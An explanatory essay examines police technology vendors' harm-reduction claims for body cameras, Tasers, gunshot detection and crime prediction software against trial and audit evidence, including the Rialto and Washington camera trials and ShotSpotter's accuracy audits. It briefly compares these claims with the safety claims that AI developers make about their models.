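# Police technology vendors' claims of reduced harm, tested against independent evidence, and what the record means for auditing AI safety claims

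## What police technology vendors promise and how a promise can be tested

Police technology vendors are private companies that sell equipment, software and data services to law enforcement agencies. Few departments can build such tools themselves (Joh, 2025, *Police Technology Experiments*), so they buy them, often on contracts that run for years. Vendors attract them with free trials, deep discounts and help in applying for public money. Some of the vendors' promises are about convenience, such as quicker paperwork. For four of their best-known products, vendors also make harm-reduction claims, which are statements that a product lowers violence, injury, death, crime or misconduct.

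A body-worn camera is a small video camera that an officer wears on the chest to record encounters with the public. It is meant to reduce officers' use of force and complaints against them, on the theory that people behave better when they know a camera is running. The most prominent vendor is Axon, an Arizona company called Taser International until 2017. It sells the cameras along with a subscription to the online service that stores the footage. According to Axon's *2025 Annual Report* (2026), the company took in $2.8 billion in 2025, and its largest group of customers is federal, state and local law enforcement in the United States.

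Axon's older product is the Taser, the leading brand of conducted energy weapon. It fires small probes that trail wires, delivering an electric current that disables a person by making the muscles seize. Police departments buy it to give officers an option short of a gun. Axon has tied the Taser to a promise to halve gun deaths between American police and the public by 2033.

Gunshot detection systems listen for gunfire and tell police where it came from. The best known is ShotSpotter, whose California maker took the name SoundThinking in 2023. SoundThinking's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) describes how the system works. The company typically mounts 15 to 25 sensors per square mile. When three or more pick up the same sharp sound, software locates the source from the times and angles at which the sound arrived, then discards noises that are clearly not gunfire. An employee listens to the rest,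 and if a sound seems to be gunfire, the police get an alert, typically within 45 seconds. At the end of 2025 the company had 178 cities under contract. The report lists "ShotSpotter Potentially Helps Save Lives" among the system's benefits, followed by figures from a few customers.

Crime prediction software uses records of past crimes to mark places where more crime is likely, so that officers can patrol there. Geolitica, which traded as PredPol until 2021, sold the most famous version. EFF, a digital rights group, said around 38 cities used it that year. SoundThinking bought a rival program, HunchLab, in 2018 and later absorbed parts of Geolitica. SoundThinking's current product, ResourceRouter, sends officers to chosen spots for short stays, often 15 minutes, and the company promises "more effective crime reduction and safer communities." According to Joh, *Time* magazine listed the predictive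 policing program in Santa Cruz, California, among the best inventions of 2011, and in 2020 the city became the first in America to ban the technology.

### Three kinds of claim

A vendor can claim that a device works as described (a camera records, or a sensor distinguishes gunshots from fireworks), that it changes what police do (officers arrive sooner or patrol different streets), or that it reduces harm. Process measures, such as response times or shell casings collected, count what police or a system do, and they are enough to test the first two kinds of claim. Testing a claim of reduced harm requires an outcome measure, which counts the harm itself, such as people shot, injured or killed.

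In December 2026, the Phoenix city council voted 8–1 to spend up to $6.1 million over five years to keep using FireFLY, a ShotSpotter competitor whose sensors are meant to detect and locate gunshots. Police commander Gabriel Lopez told Buchanan (2026, *Phoenix renews $6M contract for controversial gunshot detection tech*) that response times in the targeted areas had dropped from 18 minutes to 12, and that crime there had also dropped. He conceded that too many things had changed at once to credit FireFLY with the fall in crime, so the council had some evidence of faster responses but none that the system had reduced harm.

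An invented example shows how evidence about a device can pass for evidence about harm. Suppose a company fires 200 test shots in the city of Ashby and its detector registers 190 of them. The company can truthfully advertise 95% accuracy, and it prints the figure beside a photograph of an ambulance and the words "saving lives in Ashby." Over a year of real gunfire, the detector catches 950 of 1,000 incidents. In 60 of those 950, a bullet hits someone, but in 54 of the 60 a bystander has already called 911, so the alert adds little. In the other 6, officers reach 4 of the victims sooner because of the alert, and one of them survives as a result. Saving one life is well worth doing, but nobody could have calculated that result from the 95% figure. If the number of bystanders who call were different, the same detector could save ten people or nobody and still be 95% accurate.

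Buyers also rely on this sort of evidence. In the City of Sacramento's *Agreement Gunfire Detection System* (2025), a contract paper that favors SoundThinking over a competitor, staff argued that false alerts are less likely because an employee reviews the activations. That is a sensible reason to prefer one detector to another, but it gives no reason to expect that fewer people will be shot.

Another weakness of the 95% figure for Ashby is that it covers only gunfire, and most loud bangs in a city are something else. To judge whether an alert or a prediction adds anything, we need the base rate, which is how often the event happens anyway. Suppose that besides its 1,000 bursts of gunfire, Ashby has 20,000 firecrackers, backfires and dropped dumpsters a year, and the detector mistakes 5% of them for shots. It would produce 950 true alerts and 1,000 false ones, so more than half its alerts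 would be wrong even though it is right 95% of the time on either kind of sound. Crime forecasts raise the same problem. Software that marks a block for burglary deserves credit only if it does better than a guess based on the block's usual burglary rate.

### The counterfactual

Every harm-reduction claim implies a comparison with a counterfactual, which is what would have happened to the same people or places without the product. Nobody can observe this directly. A Taser saves a life only if the officer would otherwise have fired a gun and the person would have died. If the officer would otherwise have kept talking, using the Taser added a risk.

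Vendors usually assume that harm would have stayed at its earlier level without their product. Ashby had 100 shooting victims in the year before the detectors were installed and 80 in the year after. The vendor correctly calculates and announces a 20% reduction, but shootings were falling across the whole region. In Brackley, a neighboring city of the same size with no detectors, the number of victims fell from 100 to 82. If Ashby would have followed the same path without detectors, it would have had 18 fewer victims anyway, and the detectors account for at most 2 of the 20. A before-and-after comparison can also hide a benefit. If the count had risen to 130 in Brackley and 110 in Ashby, a critic could point to a 10% increase under the new system, even though the detectors might have spared 20 people.

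The timing of purchases makes this worse, because cities tend to buy after an unusually bad year, and a more ordinary year usually follows whatever they buy. In Axon's report, the chief executive, Rick Smith, writes that gun deaths between police and the public in 2025 were down nearly 10% from their peak. That starting point is flattering because any other year would also show a decline from the peak. Smith also cites a county sheriff's office that reported 42% fewer shootings by deputies and gave part of the credit to the newest Taser and Axon's virtual reality training. His letter doesn't name the office or give the counts. A drop from 12 shootings to 7 would be enough to produce that figure, and a company with so many customers can nearly always find one that had a good year. Smith correctly adds that it is "too early to claim direct causation."

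The Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, an advocacy group critical of police surveillance, found that Flock, a seller of license plate readers, advertised a 43% decrease in crime in Dayton, Ohio, that came before the city had installed the readers. The group's evidence against another Flock claim, a 70% reduction in burglaries in San Marino, California, is less conclusive. The group says burglaries rose there in the three years after installation. This casts real doubt on the 70% figure but does not show that the readers had no effect, because burglaries might have risen further without them.

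### Ways to build a comparison

The best substitute for the counterfactual is a randomized controlled trial, in which researchers assign the product by chance to officers, shifts or neighborhoods. The groups then differ only by luck and the product. A department with 400 officers, for example, might randomly draw 200 names to wear cameras. Researchers don't need to identify the hot-tempered officers, because the draw spreads them across both groups.

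Some of the 200 will leave their cameras off. An intention-to-treat analysis still counts them as camera officers, because it compares the groups as the lottery assigned them. Officers who leave their cameras off are probably not typical, so dropping them would bring back the differences between groups that the lottery removed. The analysis also measures what happens when a department hands out cameras to the officers it has, which is what a police chief needs to know.

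Assigning a product by lottery does not prevent spillover, which is an effect of the product on people or places in the comparison group. If an officer without a camera answers a call beside an officer who wears one, the camera records both, and the trial will tend to understate the effect of cameras. A trial of extra patrols will overstate their effect if they push burglars into a neighboring street that belongs to the comparison group.

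Cities rarely assign gunshot sensors at random, because they put them where shootings happen. Researchers therefore use a quasi-experiment, which builds a comparison group without random assignment. One common form is difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in places that did not get the product from the change in places that did. For Ashby and Brackley that is (80 − 100) − (82 − 100) = −2, or 2 fewer people shot. This estimate is valid only if the number of people shot would have changed by the same amount in both cities without the sensors. Researchers can check whether the two cities had parallel trends in earlier years, which would support the assumption but could not rule out another cause, such as Ashby hiring 50 officers in the month the sensors went up.

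Sometimes no single city resembles Ashby closely enough, so researchers use a synthetic control, which is a weighted mix of cities without detectors. The mix might be 50% Brackley, 30% a port city and 20% a college town, with the weights set so that its shootings match Ashby's over the years before the detectors arrived. The estimated effect is the difference in shootings between Ashby and the mix after that. To see whether this difference is unusual, researchers repeat the procedure on cities that never bought detectors. If those cities show differences just as large, Ashby's is weak evidence that the detectors had an effect.

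Any design produces an estimate with a margin of error, usually given as a 95% confidence interval, which is the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data. Ashby's interval is very wide because counts this small vary a lot from year to year. If shootings happen independently of one another, the interval around the estimate of 2 fewer victims runs from about 39 fewer to about 35 more. That range includes both zero and the vendor's figure of 20 fewer, so the comparison doesn't show whether the detectors work. A critic who cites "no significant effect" from a study like this as proof that the product is useless makes as big a mistake as the vendor.

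Auditors can review alerts, forecasts, dispatch logs and incident reports, and count how many alerts led to a shell casing or a victim, or how many forecasts matched a reported crime. Such an audit is relatively cheap and can disprove an inflated claim about how well a product works. It has no comparison group, so it cannot measure an effect on harm. The records can also miss gunfire, because an officer may not find a casing even when someone fired a gun.

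### Who does the testing

Independent evidence comes from a study whose funding, data access, analysis and publication the vendor does not control. Independence comes in degrees, because a vendor may control some of these and not others. A professor on a public grant may still need the vendor's permission to see the alert log. A vendor may pay for a study but commit in advance to letting the professor publish any result, which is much better than a study whose publication it can block. The Phoenix response times came from the police department, the customer whose purchase is in question.

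Sources independent of the vendor can also take sides. The Surveillance Technology Oversight Project used foundation money and outside reviewers, one of them from EFF, for its report, but it plainly wants police to buy less of this equipment. ITIF's *Police Tech*, a 2023 report from a technology think tank, argues for faster adoption and repeats the accuracy rate that ShotSpotter claims for itself.

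The two camps nonetheless ask for rather similar remedies. ITIF wants police departments to run pilot studies of new tools and the federal Justice Department to do more research on whether they work. The Surveillance Technology Oversight Project wants the Federal Trade Commission, which regulates advertising, to hold vendors to the standard of "competent and reliable scientific evidence" that it applies to health and safety claims. Joh complains that police departments already run experiments on the public, some with no clear hypothesis and little evaluation. A pilot can have the same problems. Chicago stopped using ShotSpotter in 2024, and by November 2026, according to CBS News' *City making changes to Chicago's gunshot detection pilot program*, it was revising a plan to test gunshot detection. Such a test can provide evidence about harm only if the city chooses the comparison neighborhoods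 beforehand.

AI developers are now in roughly the position these vendors have been in for years, and one of the vendors, SoundThinking, now calls itself a "physical-world AI company." A developer makes a safety claim when it states that a model or safeguard keeps some harm or risk low, or has reduced it. The developer usually holds the model, the usage logs and most of the test results, and the businesses and governments that rely on the claim cannot easily check it. A developer that goes from "our filter blocks 95% of test prompts" to "fewer people come to harm" makes the same inference the company made in Ashby. Outsiders have had some two decades to test that inference for police technology against counts of people hurt and killed.

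## Body-worn cameras: from the Rialto trial to the Washington trial

Axon, then called Taser International, launched its Flex body camera in 2012 and began promoting it to reporters. *Police Body-Worn Cameras and Axon Enterprise's Claims in Media* (Laming and Schneider, 2021) examined 233 news reports from 2012 to 2018 and found claims by Axon employees about the cameras in 42 of them. At first the company mostly promised that the cameras would protect officers. Its chief executive, Rick Smith, told a Philadelphia newspaper in 2012 that an officer's own recording was "the best weapon" against allegations. By 2014 a vice president was saying that the cameras were "ultimately making communities safer," a harm-reduction claim too vague to test.

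According to Laming and Schneider, Axon made some of its claims before anyone had published empirical research on body cameras, and many had no evidence behind them. The first point is slightly overstated, because their own literature review cites British evaluations from 2007 and 2011, though neither was a randomized trial and nobody had yet published one in 2012. They chose quotations to illustrate their themes, not to measure how often Axon exaggerated, and they acknowledge that some of the statements about saving lives very likely referred to Tasers as well. Their argument about cost is no more rigorous than Axon's. Axon said that cameras would save taxpayers money, and they respond by citing two police departments that had to hire staff to handle the footage, which doesn't show whether the savings elsewhere were larger.

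They also concede that later studies supported some of Axon's early claims, especially that cameras reduce force. In Birmingham, England, researchers randomized 430 shifts and found 35% less force on the shifts with cameras. A vendor can be right even when it makes a claim without evidence. Judging whether Axon was right depends on how much the early trials could show, and the most influential was in Rialto, California.

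### The Rialto trial

*The Effect of Police Body-Worn Cameras on Use of Force* (Ariel, Farrar and Sutherland, 2015) describes the first randomized trial of body cameras, which ran for twelve months from February 2012 in Rialto, a city of about 100,000 residents. All 54 of the city's frontline officers took part. The researchers randomized shifts rather than officers, because two groups of 27 officers would have been too small to reveal anything but a very large effect. Each week a computer program assigned every patrol shift to either cameras or no cameras. On camera shifts, officers recorded nearly every encounter and told people they were recording. Taser International worked with the researchers to supply the cameras, and William Farrar, who co-wrote the paper, was Rialto's police chief.

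Over the year, officers used force 8 times in 489 shifts with cameras and 17 times in 499 shifts without them. Force here means anything beyond a basic hold, such as pepper spray, a baton, a Taser, a police dog or a gun. The rate was 52% lower with cameras, at 1.64 incidents per 100 shifts compared with 3.41 without.

With only 25 incidents in all, luck could account for much of that gap. A rough 95% confidence interval comes from the logarithm of the ratio, whose standard error (how much the estimate varies by chance) is about √(1/8 + 1/17) = 0.43. Going 1.96 standard errors in each direction and converting back gives a ratio between 0.21 and 1.11, which ranges from a 79% fall to an 11% rise. Ariel and colleagues got practically the same range from their own model. If three of the 17 incidents had happened on camera shifts instead, the reduction would have been 20%. The interval may also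 be too narrow, because the calculation assumes the 988 shifts were independent, but the same 54 officers worked all of them.

The researchers also calculated force per 1,000 contacts with the public. By that measure the difference was statistically significant, meaning the interval excluded zero, and CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department site that rates crime programs, reports the result this way. But the contacts happen after the random assignment. An officer who knows a camera is running may stop more or fewer people, which can change force per contact even if the amount of force stays the same. Counting force per shift avoids this problem, but the result by that measure is uncertain.

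The trial is also known for an 88% fall in complaints against officers, from 24 in the year before the trial to 3 during it. This figure compares the whole department before and during the trial and does not use the random assignment of shifts. Of the 3 complaints during the trial, 2 concerned shifts with cameras and 1 concerned a shift without them. The randomized comparison therefore gives no sign that cameras reduced complaints, and 3 complaints are too few to show an effect either way.

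*The Effect of Police Body Cameras*, a January 2015 post on the popular economics blog Marginal Revolution, missed that distinction. It said the first randomized trial showed that cameras "sharply reduce" both force and complaints. This overstated the certainty of the result for force, which was promising but imprecise, and the randomized comparison did not show that cameras reduced complaints.

Ariel and colleagues reply that the same officers worked both kinds of shift, so they may have learned restraint on camera and kept it up on the days without one. Such spillover would mean that the comparison between shifts understates what cameras can do. Recorded force across the department also fell, from 67 incidents in the year before the trial to 25 during it. But the design cannot separate a lasting effect of cameras from any other change in Rialto in 2012. Complaints had already varied between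 24 and 51 a year over the previous three years, and the officers knew that they were part of an experiment.

### The Washington trial

The obvious remedy was to randomize officers in a department large enough to allow it, such as Washington, DC's. The city's law required every officer to have a camera by the end of 2016, and because the city was handing them out in stages, it could choose by lottery who got them first. Yokum, Ravishankar and Coppock, in *A randomized control trial evaluating the effects of police body-worn cameras* (2019), report on 2,224 officers, of whom 1,189 received cameras and 1,035 did not. Yokum worked in the city administrator's office and Ravishankar in the police chief's, so the team was not independent of the customer. But the city had publicly backed the cameras, so it was unlikely to want a finding that they had little effect.

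The researchers randomly assigned cameras within blocks, which are groups of similar people. They first separated officers by police district or special unit. In most of these groups, they then paired officers who were similar in characteristics such as sex, race, length of service and past use of force, and randomly gave a camera to one officer in each pair. A single random draw across all officers could by chance have sent most of the cameras to one rough district. Blocking prevents that and makes the estimate more precise.

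In October 2016 the team published its analysis plan, which committed it to particular outcomes and methods. The commitment mattered because the trial measured dozens of things, from traffic tickets to court appearances. A researcher who tests 40 outcomes when nothing has changed can expect about two to look statistically significant by chance. In the appendix, *Supplementary Materials*, Yokum, Ravishankar and Coppock (2019) say that they later tried other statistical models and got a few statistically significant results. They tell readers to distrust these results because they appeared only under particular models.

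When the researchers wrote the plan, they had already seen results from two pilot districts, where officers with cameras had used force 28% less often than officers without them. The interval around that estimate was very wide, from about two-thirds less force to 10% more. The researchers wrote that they expected cameras to change many of the outcomes. If the city had stopped the trial there, a vendor could have advertised a 28% reduction from a randomized trial.

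The researchers then compared officers by the group the lottery had assigned them to, whether or not they followed the assignment (an intention-to-treat analysis). Some officers never used their cameras, and some who weren't assigned a camera got one. Even so, officers in the camera group uploaded about 665 videos a year each, compared with 14 in the other group, so the lottery created a large difference in recording. The comparison covered about seven months in each district. Two teams of statisticians analyzed the data separately, so that a coding mistake by one would make their results differ.

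Among the 1,922 officers in the seven regular districts, those with cameras reported 74 more uses of force per 1,000 officers a year. The standard error was 87, which gives a 95% interval of 74 ± 1.96 × 87, or from about 97 fewer to 244 more. Officers without cameras used force about 807 times per 1,000 officers a year, according to the appendix, so the interval runs from a 12% fall to a 30% rise. The table shows the same calculation for other outcomes.

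| Outcome, per 1,000 officers a year | Without cameras | Difference with cameras | 95% interval | Interval as share of base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All uses of force | 807 | +74 | −97 to +244 | −12% to +30% |
| Serious force | 36 | +14 | −14 to +41 | −38% to +114% |
| Force at night | 475 | −33 | −161 to +95 | −34% to +20% |
| Complaints | 280 | +57 | −24 to +138 | −9% to +49% |

A fall as large as Rialto's 52% would have meant about 420 fewer uses of force per 1,000 officers in Washington. That is more than five standard errors below the trial's estimate, so the trial rules it out there. An 88% fall in complaints is even further from the data. The plan's main analysis, a regression that adjusts for each officer's background and past record, is less favorable still. Its estimate is 133 more uses of force, with an interval from 31 fewer to 296 more.

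The two trials do not contradict each other. Rialto's interval for force ran from a 79% fall to an 11% rise, and Washington's partly overlaps it. It was a mistake to treat Rialto's 52% figure as precise. Washington's interval is much narrower because its trial included more than 900 uses of force, estimated from its rates, against 25 in Rialto.

Critics of cameras tend to overlook the limits of the Washington result. The trial did not rule out a fall of up to 12% in all force, which a police chief might reasonably think worth having. The estimate is much less precise for serious force, which includes shootings, baton strikes, dog bites and injuries that require a hospital. Because such incidents are rare, the interval includes both a fall of more than a third and a doubling. Even the largest trial of its time could not show whether cameras prevent a moderate share of shootings and serious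 injuries, the harms that may matter most.

### Could Washington have missed an effect?

Yokum and colleagues consider several reasons why cameras might work even though their trial didn't show it, one being that Washington is unusual. *Evaluating the Effects of Police Body-Worn Cameras* (Yokum, Ravishankar and Coppock, 2017), an earlier version of the paper, notes that the department had gone through years of reform under federal oversight after investigators found a pattern of excessive force. The cameras may therefore have arrived after the easiest improvements had been made. Yokum and colleagues answer that each of their seven districts can be treated as a small experiment, and none showed a significant effect. This answer is weaker than it sounds, because the pilot figures show how little can be learned from one or two districts, and all seven belong to the same department with the same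 history. The trial cannot show what cameras would do in a badly run department that had not gone through such reforms.

Spillover is a more serious possibility, because officers with and without cameras often worked together. About a third of calls drew only officers without cameras, a third only officers with cameras, and the rest both. In 2017 the researchers took the share of calls with no camera officer as some support for the spillover explanation. In 2019 they cited essentially the same share as a sign that officers without cameras frequently worked with none nearby, which counts against it. Both readings are fair, so it is useful to estimate how large an effect spillover could hide.

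Suppose a camera is present at half the calls that officers without cameras attend, force is otherwise equally likely on every call, and a camera at the scene halves force no matter who wears it. Officers without cameras would then use 75% as much force as in a city with no cameras, and officers with cameras would use 50% as much. The trial would show a fall of one-third, well outside its interval. Working backward from the 12% limit, this kind of spillover could hide a true reduction of up to about 21%, but not a halving.

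Cameras might also have changed habits across the whole department, including among officers who were never near one. The researchers compared the 90 days before and after the cameras arrived and saw no drop in either group, which makes a sudden department-wide change unlikely. But a before-and-after comparison cannot rule one out, as the researchers had acknowledged in their analysis plan. People were filming police on their phones and the country was arguing about police shootings, so every officer might have been acting as if on camera. The design could not distinguish this from cameras having no effect.

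To examine the influence of phones, the researchers looked at police use of force at night, when bystanders film less. They found no significant effect, and they acknowledge that they had not planned this test. The interval runs from a 34% fall to a 20% rise, so the result is weak evidence. If phones already have the effect that police cameras were meant to have, body cameras add nothing, and that should matter to a buyer whatever the reason.

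Officers used the cameras routinely. On 98% of days in 2016, the department had at least as many videos as calls attended by an officer with a camera. Officers may still have failed to record when they used force. The daily totals can't rule this out, because a day with more videos than calls could still include a fight that nobody filmed.

The hardest problem is that officers report their own uses of force. An officer who knows that there is a video may report a shove that would once have gone unmentioned, so recorded force could rise even if real force fell. Yokum and colleagues admit that they cannot separate changes in reporting from changes in force, though they doubt that the real effect was large when the recorded one was so small. Complaints offer a partial check, since they come from civilians, and they did not fall either. The Rialto trial also relied on officers' reports, so neither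 trial has a fully independent count of the harm that cameras are supposed to reduce.

### The argument about discretion

Before Washington reported its results, a group that included two of the Rialto researchers repeated the Rialto design elsewhere. Their ten trials covered 2,122 officers in eight police departments and randomly assigned 4,915 shifts. On average, cameras made almost no difference to the use of force. The estimate was a rise of 0.02 standard deviations, with an interval from a fall of 0.09 to a rise of 0.13. According to Laming and Schneider's summary, the researchers also found that officers were assaulted more often when they wore cameras, the opposite of what Axon had promised about officers' safety.

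The average concealed large differences between sites. *Increases in police use of force in the presence of body-worn cameras* (Ariel, Sutherland and colleagues, 2016) argues that these differences depended on who decided when to record. On camera shifts, the protocol required officers to record every encounter, with a few exceptions, and to warn people that they were being filmed. On other shifts, officers had to leave the cameras behind. The researchers checked compliance using the cameras' data. They counted a violation if a shift without cameras produced even one minute of footage or a camera shift produced none.

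In the three sites where officers followed the protocol on both kinds of shift, use of force was 37% lower on camera shifts. In four sites officers followed the protocol on neither kind of shift, and use of force did not differ, as one would expect if both kinds of shift were much the same. In the remaining three, officers did not record on the shifts without cameras but chose when to record on camera shifts, and use of force was 71% higher on camera shifts. Ariel and colleagues conclude that cameras can reduce force if departments leave officers little choice about when to record.

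This theory is plausible, and the researchers specified the subgroups in advance, which makes it less likely that they searched the data for a favourable result. But the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence from the trials themselves. Cameras were randomly assigned to shifts within each site, but whether a site followed the rules was not randomly assigned. A department whose officers record everything they are supposed to record may also have stricter supervisors, better training or fewer officers who want to hide something. With three sites in a group, one unusual department could account for much of the result.

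The 71% rise is also hard to explain with this theory. Ariel and colleagues compare a camera to a pill, which does nothing for a patient who doesn't take it. On that analogy, letting officers choose should weaken the effect, or at worst remove it, but should not make force more common than with no camera. Perhaps suspects become angrier when an officer switches on a camera in the middle of an argument, but the trials did not test this. The measure may also explain part of the rise, because the researchers counted force per arrest. In an experiment they cite from Mesa, Arizona, officers with cameras were less likely to make an arrest. If the same happened at these sites, force per arrest could rise without any rise in force.

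The Washington trial, which was not one of the ten, can be used to test whether limiting officers' discretion is enough to reduce force substantially. The department required officers to start recording as soon as they received a call, and the volume of footage suggests that they generally did. The largest fall in force consistent with the data is 12%, or about 21% after allowing for the spillover calculated above, and both are below 37%. Discretion may explain part of the variation between cities, but a strict recording policy evidently does not guarantee a large effect.

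The theory is also less reassuring to a buyer than it looks, because a city has to give its cameras to the officers it already employs. A vendor who quotes the 37% figure should therefore say which departments it came from and also report the 71% figure.

### Volunteers and the pooled evidence

Some later trials found benefits. *The Benefits of Body-Worn Cameras*, by Braga, Coldren and colleagues, reports on a randomized trial in Las Vegas. Officers with cameras had fewer complaints and fewer reports of force than officers without them, and they also made more arrests and issued more citations. In Orlando, Florida, researchers gave cameras to 46 officers and none to 43 others. The camera group had fewer serious complaints from the public and was less likely to use force when people resisted.

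Both trials randomized individual officers, so no officer worked on both sides of the comparison. In both cities the officers had volunteered, as Jefferys, Crubaugh and colleagues (2025) noted in *Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis Findings*, their review for the American Institutes for Research, a nonprofit research organization. The officers were randomized after volunteering, so the comparison is fair, but it measures the effect of cameras on officers who were willing to wear them. In the review's pooled results for the two trials, force and complaints were 31% lower with cameras.

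The review's estimates for volunteers, for officers who had no choice, and for studies that did not say were statistically indistinguishable. They do not support the conclusion that cameras work for willing officers and fail with reluctant ones, and the review does not draw it. The review also gives two different intervals for volunteers, a 47% to 0.1% reduction in the summary and a 48% to 8% reduction in the results. Jefferys and colleagues add that the two trials were among the earliest, when officers may have expected supervisors to watch far more footage than supervisors could.

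Novelty could matter for the same reason. In Spokane, Washington, researchers gave cameras to one group of officers six months before another group. Laming and Schneider report that force and complaints fell in each group after its cameras arrived, then rose again in the group that had received them first. A six-month trial may therefore measure a temporary improvement. Fading novelty cannot explain the result in Washington, DC, where force did not fall even at the start.

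Reviews that pool many studies are less affected by the peculiarities of one city. Earlier reviews had associated cameras with reductions in force. In 2020, the criminologist Cynthia Lum and colleagues examined 30 camera studies and, as Jefferys and colleagues report, found the evidence less consistent than those reviews had suggested and judged their conclusion premature.

In a broader 2025 review, Jefferys and colleagues screened 4,510 records for studies of any reform meant to reduce police force in the United States, and kept 18 that had a credible comparison group and usable figures. Half were randomized trials. On average, police used force 11% less often with a reform than without one, with an interval from 25% less to 5% more. There were 18% fewer complaints, with an interval from 39% fewer to 12% more. Neither result was statistically significant.

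Only ten of the 18 studies concern cameras. The others cover reforms such as de-escalation training, federal oversight and education requirements for new officers, so the review's 11% reduction in force is an estimate for all these reforms together. The review gives no figure for cameras alone. Its closest estimate is a 16% reduction in force and complaints combined, based on 13 studies of policies, ten of which concerned cameras. The interval for that estimate also includes zero, running from a 32% reduction to a 4% increase.

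The reviewers also calculated a prediction interval, the range in which a new study's result would probably fall. For force, it runs from a 35% reduction to a 22% increase, so we should expect moderate benefits in one city and none in another. Jefferys and colleagues could say little about why some studies found benefits and others didn't, because few had measured how faithfully officers carried out the reform. They also suspect some publication bias, the tendency for studies with disappointing results to go unpublished. Their statistical test for it was inconclusive, but if they are right, the true average effect is closer to zero than the published studies suggest.

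## Gunshot detection: what the 97% accuracy figure measures

SoundThinking says that ShotSpotter is 97% accurate and that only 0.5% of its alerts are false. This claim is about the device rather than harm, but it matters because if many alerts are really firecrackers, the system is sending armed officers to look for gunmen who aren't there, and every statistic calculated from the alerts is wrong too.

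### From a sound to an alert

ShotSpotter locates a bang partly from the times at which it reached different sensors. Sound travels about 340 meters a second (Max, 2023, *SoundThinking's Black-Box Gunshot Detection Method*), so if one sensor picks up a bang a second before another, the source is about 340 meters closer to the first. That puts the source somewhere on a curve, and a third sensor gives a second curve that crosses the first at the source. In a city, though, a bang may reach a sensor only after bouncing off a building. A delay of a tenth of a second makes the source seem 34 meters farther from that sensor, and the company counts a location more than 25 meters off as an error.

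An Associated Press report republished by NCJA, a criminal justice association, describes the confidential manual for the employees who review possible gunfire. They consider whether the sound has the cadence of gunfire and whether its waveform looks like "a sideways Christmas tree." In New York in June 2023, alerts took an average of 43 seconds to reach the police. In Chicago, police analysts passed the alerts to the city's dispatchers, and officers could also see them on their phones.

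Over eleven months of 2021 in Chicago, the software classified about 691,000 sounds as gunfire and reviewers rejected 94% of them, leaving 43,060, according to company figures that Max cites. Because there were so many sounds to reject, wrongly accepting just 1% of the non-gunfire sounds would make about 15% of the alerts false, and accepting 3% would make nearly half false. For the company's figure of 0.5% to be right, reviewers could accept only about one in 3,000. SoundThinking's *Response to Campaign Zero Claims* (2024), a reply to a group that campaigns against ShotSpotter, says reviewers must detect gunfire with 99% accuracy to complete their training. Experienced reviewers may be much more accurate than that, as the company's 0.5% figure requires.

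### What Edgeworth checked

SoundThinking's evidence for the 97% figure is a set of audits it commissioned from Edgeworth, a consulting firm. Edgeworth Analytics' *Independent Audit of the ShotSpotter Accuracy* (2022) covers 672,496 alerts from 2019 to 2021. It reports an accuracy of 97.69% and that 0.36% of the alerts were false. An update, Edgeworth Economics' *Independent Audit of the ShotSpotter Accuracy, 2019-2022* (2023), reports almost the same figures for 2022.

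Edgeworth used three kinds of data, all supplied by the company: the number of alerts in each place, the errors that customers had reported (with the company's verdict on each), and samples of the monthly scorecards that customers receive. It checked that the scorecards matched the other data and recalculated the accuracy rate. This would catch misreporting of the company's records, but it cannot show whether the records are right. Edgeworth lists no recordings, police reports or test shots among its data.

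The audit doesn't print a formula. SoundThinking describes the one in its contracts, which amounts to this:

accuracy = 1 − (false positives + false negatives) ÷ (alerts + false negatives)

A false positive is an alert for something that wasn't gunfire, and a false negative is gunfire that produced no alert. Edgeworth's categories also include gunfire that the system put in the wrong place. An error enters the data only if a customer reports it and the company, after reviewing the case, agrees. **If no customer reports an error, the alert counts as correct.**

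Suppose a city gets 1,000 alerts, 400 of them caused by firecrackers. Officers find nothing at those 400 locations, and the department reports 4 of the false alerts as mistakes. If the system missed no gunfire, the formula gives an accuracy of 99.6%, although only 60% of the alerts were correct.

Something like this may have happened in Chicago. Max reports that defense lawyers subpoenaed every request the city sent ShotSpotter in 2020 to reclassify a sound, and the company produced a list of 27. ShotSpotter sent Chicago about 34,000 alerts that year, so even if all 27 requests concerned false alarms, the city disputed fewer than one alert in a thousand. Max heads the forensic science division of a public defender's office and has an interest in discrediting the system, but the list came from the company.

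SoundThinking replies that police have a financial reason to report errors, because the fees they pay go down if accuracy falls below 90%. That is a fair point about missed shootings, which tend to leave a victim or a witness. It is weaker for false alarms, because an officer who finds an empty street doesn't know whether there was a shot. The company also says it is "standard practice" for police to report errors "rather than confirm ShotSpotter alerts," so the absence of a complaint doesn't mean anyone checked the alert.

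Edgeworth saw that the result depended on how diligently customers report errors, and tried to test whether this mattered. It recalculated accuracy without the customers that reported errors least often, removing first the bottom 5% and then the bottom 10%. With new, pilot and departing customers also excluded, accuracy for 2019 fell from 97.39% to 97.03% and then to 96.65%. It also fell in the other years, always by less than one percentage point. Edgeworth concluded that accuracy "does not appear to be sensitive" to differences in reporting.

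The figure fell, as we would expect if poor reporting inflates it. The small size of the fall is not reassuring, because the test assumes that the remaining 90% of customers reported properly. If every department reports one false alarm in fifty, removing the worst tenth barely changes the figure. Edgeworth also tried assuming that the least diligent customers reported errors as often as the customer at the 5th or 10th percentile, but that customer is hardly diligent either. Keeping only the most diligent customers, or finding one that had investigated every alert, would have been more informative.

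### What police find when they arrive

The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *The Chicago Police Department's Use of ShotSpotter Technology* (2021) used the city's dispatch records, which the vendor does not control. Police responded to 50,176 alerts between January 2020 and May 2021, and 41,830 of them have a recorded outcome. In 4,556 cases, officers filed a report of a crime that probably involved a gun. That is 10.9% of the alerts with a recorded outcome, as the body of the report correctly says. The summary gives 9.1%, but that is the share of all 50,176 alerts.

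Neither percentage measures accuracy. Of the cases with a recorded outcome, officers closed 70% under a code that means only "other police service," which could cover a firecracker or a shooting that left no trace. The 4,556 cases also include illegal gun possession, so if officers responded to a firecracker and found a man with an illegal gun, the case could count as a success for the detector.

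Critics have often treated the remaining cases as false alarms. A one-page summary from the University of Michigan (2026) refers to "false positive" reports and cites a finding that 89% of Chicago alerts led to no gun-related crime. The finding was actually that police *recorded* no such crime after those alerts. Matthews, Murray and Dean (2022), in *The need for rigorous software verification and validation of ShotSpotter*, say that police found no evidence of a gun crime after 45,620 of the alerts. That number includes the 8,346 alerts for which the city recorded no outcome at all. Including them counts missing records against the company, which itself counts an alert as gunfire when police report nothing.

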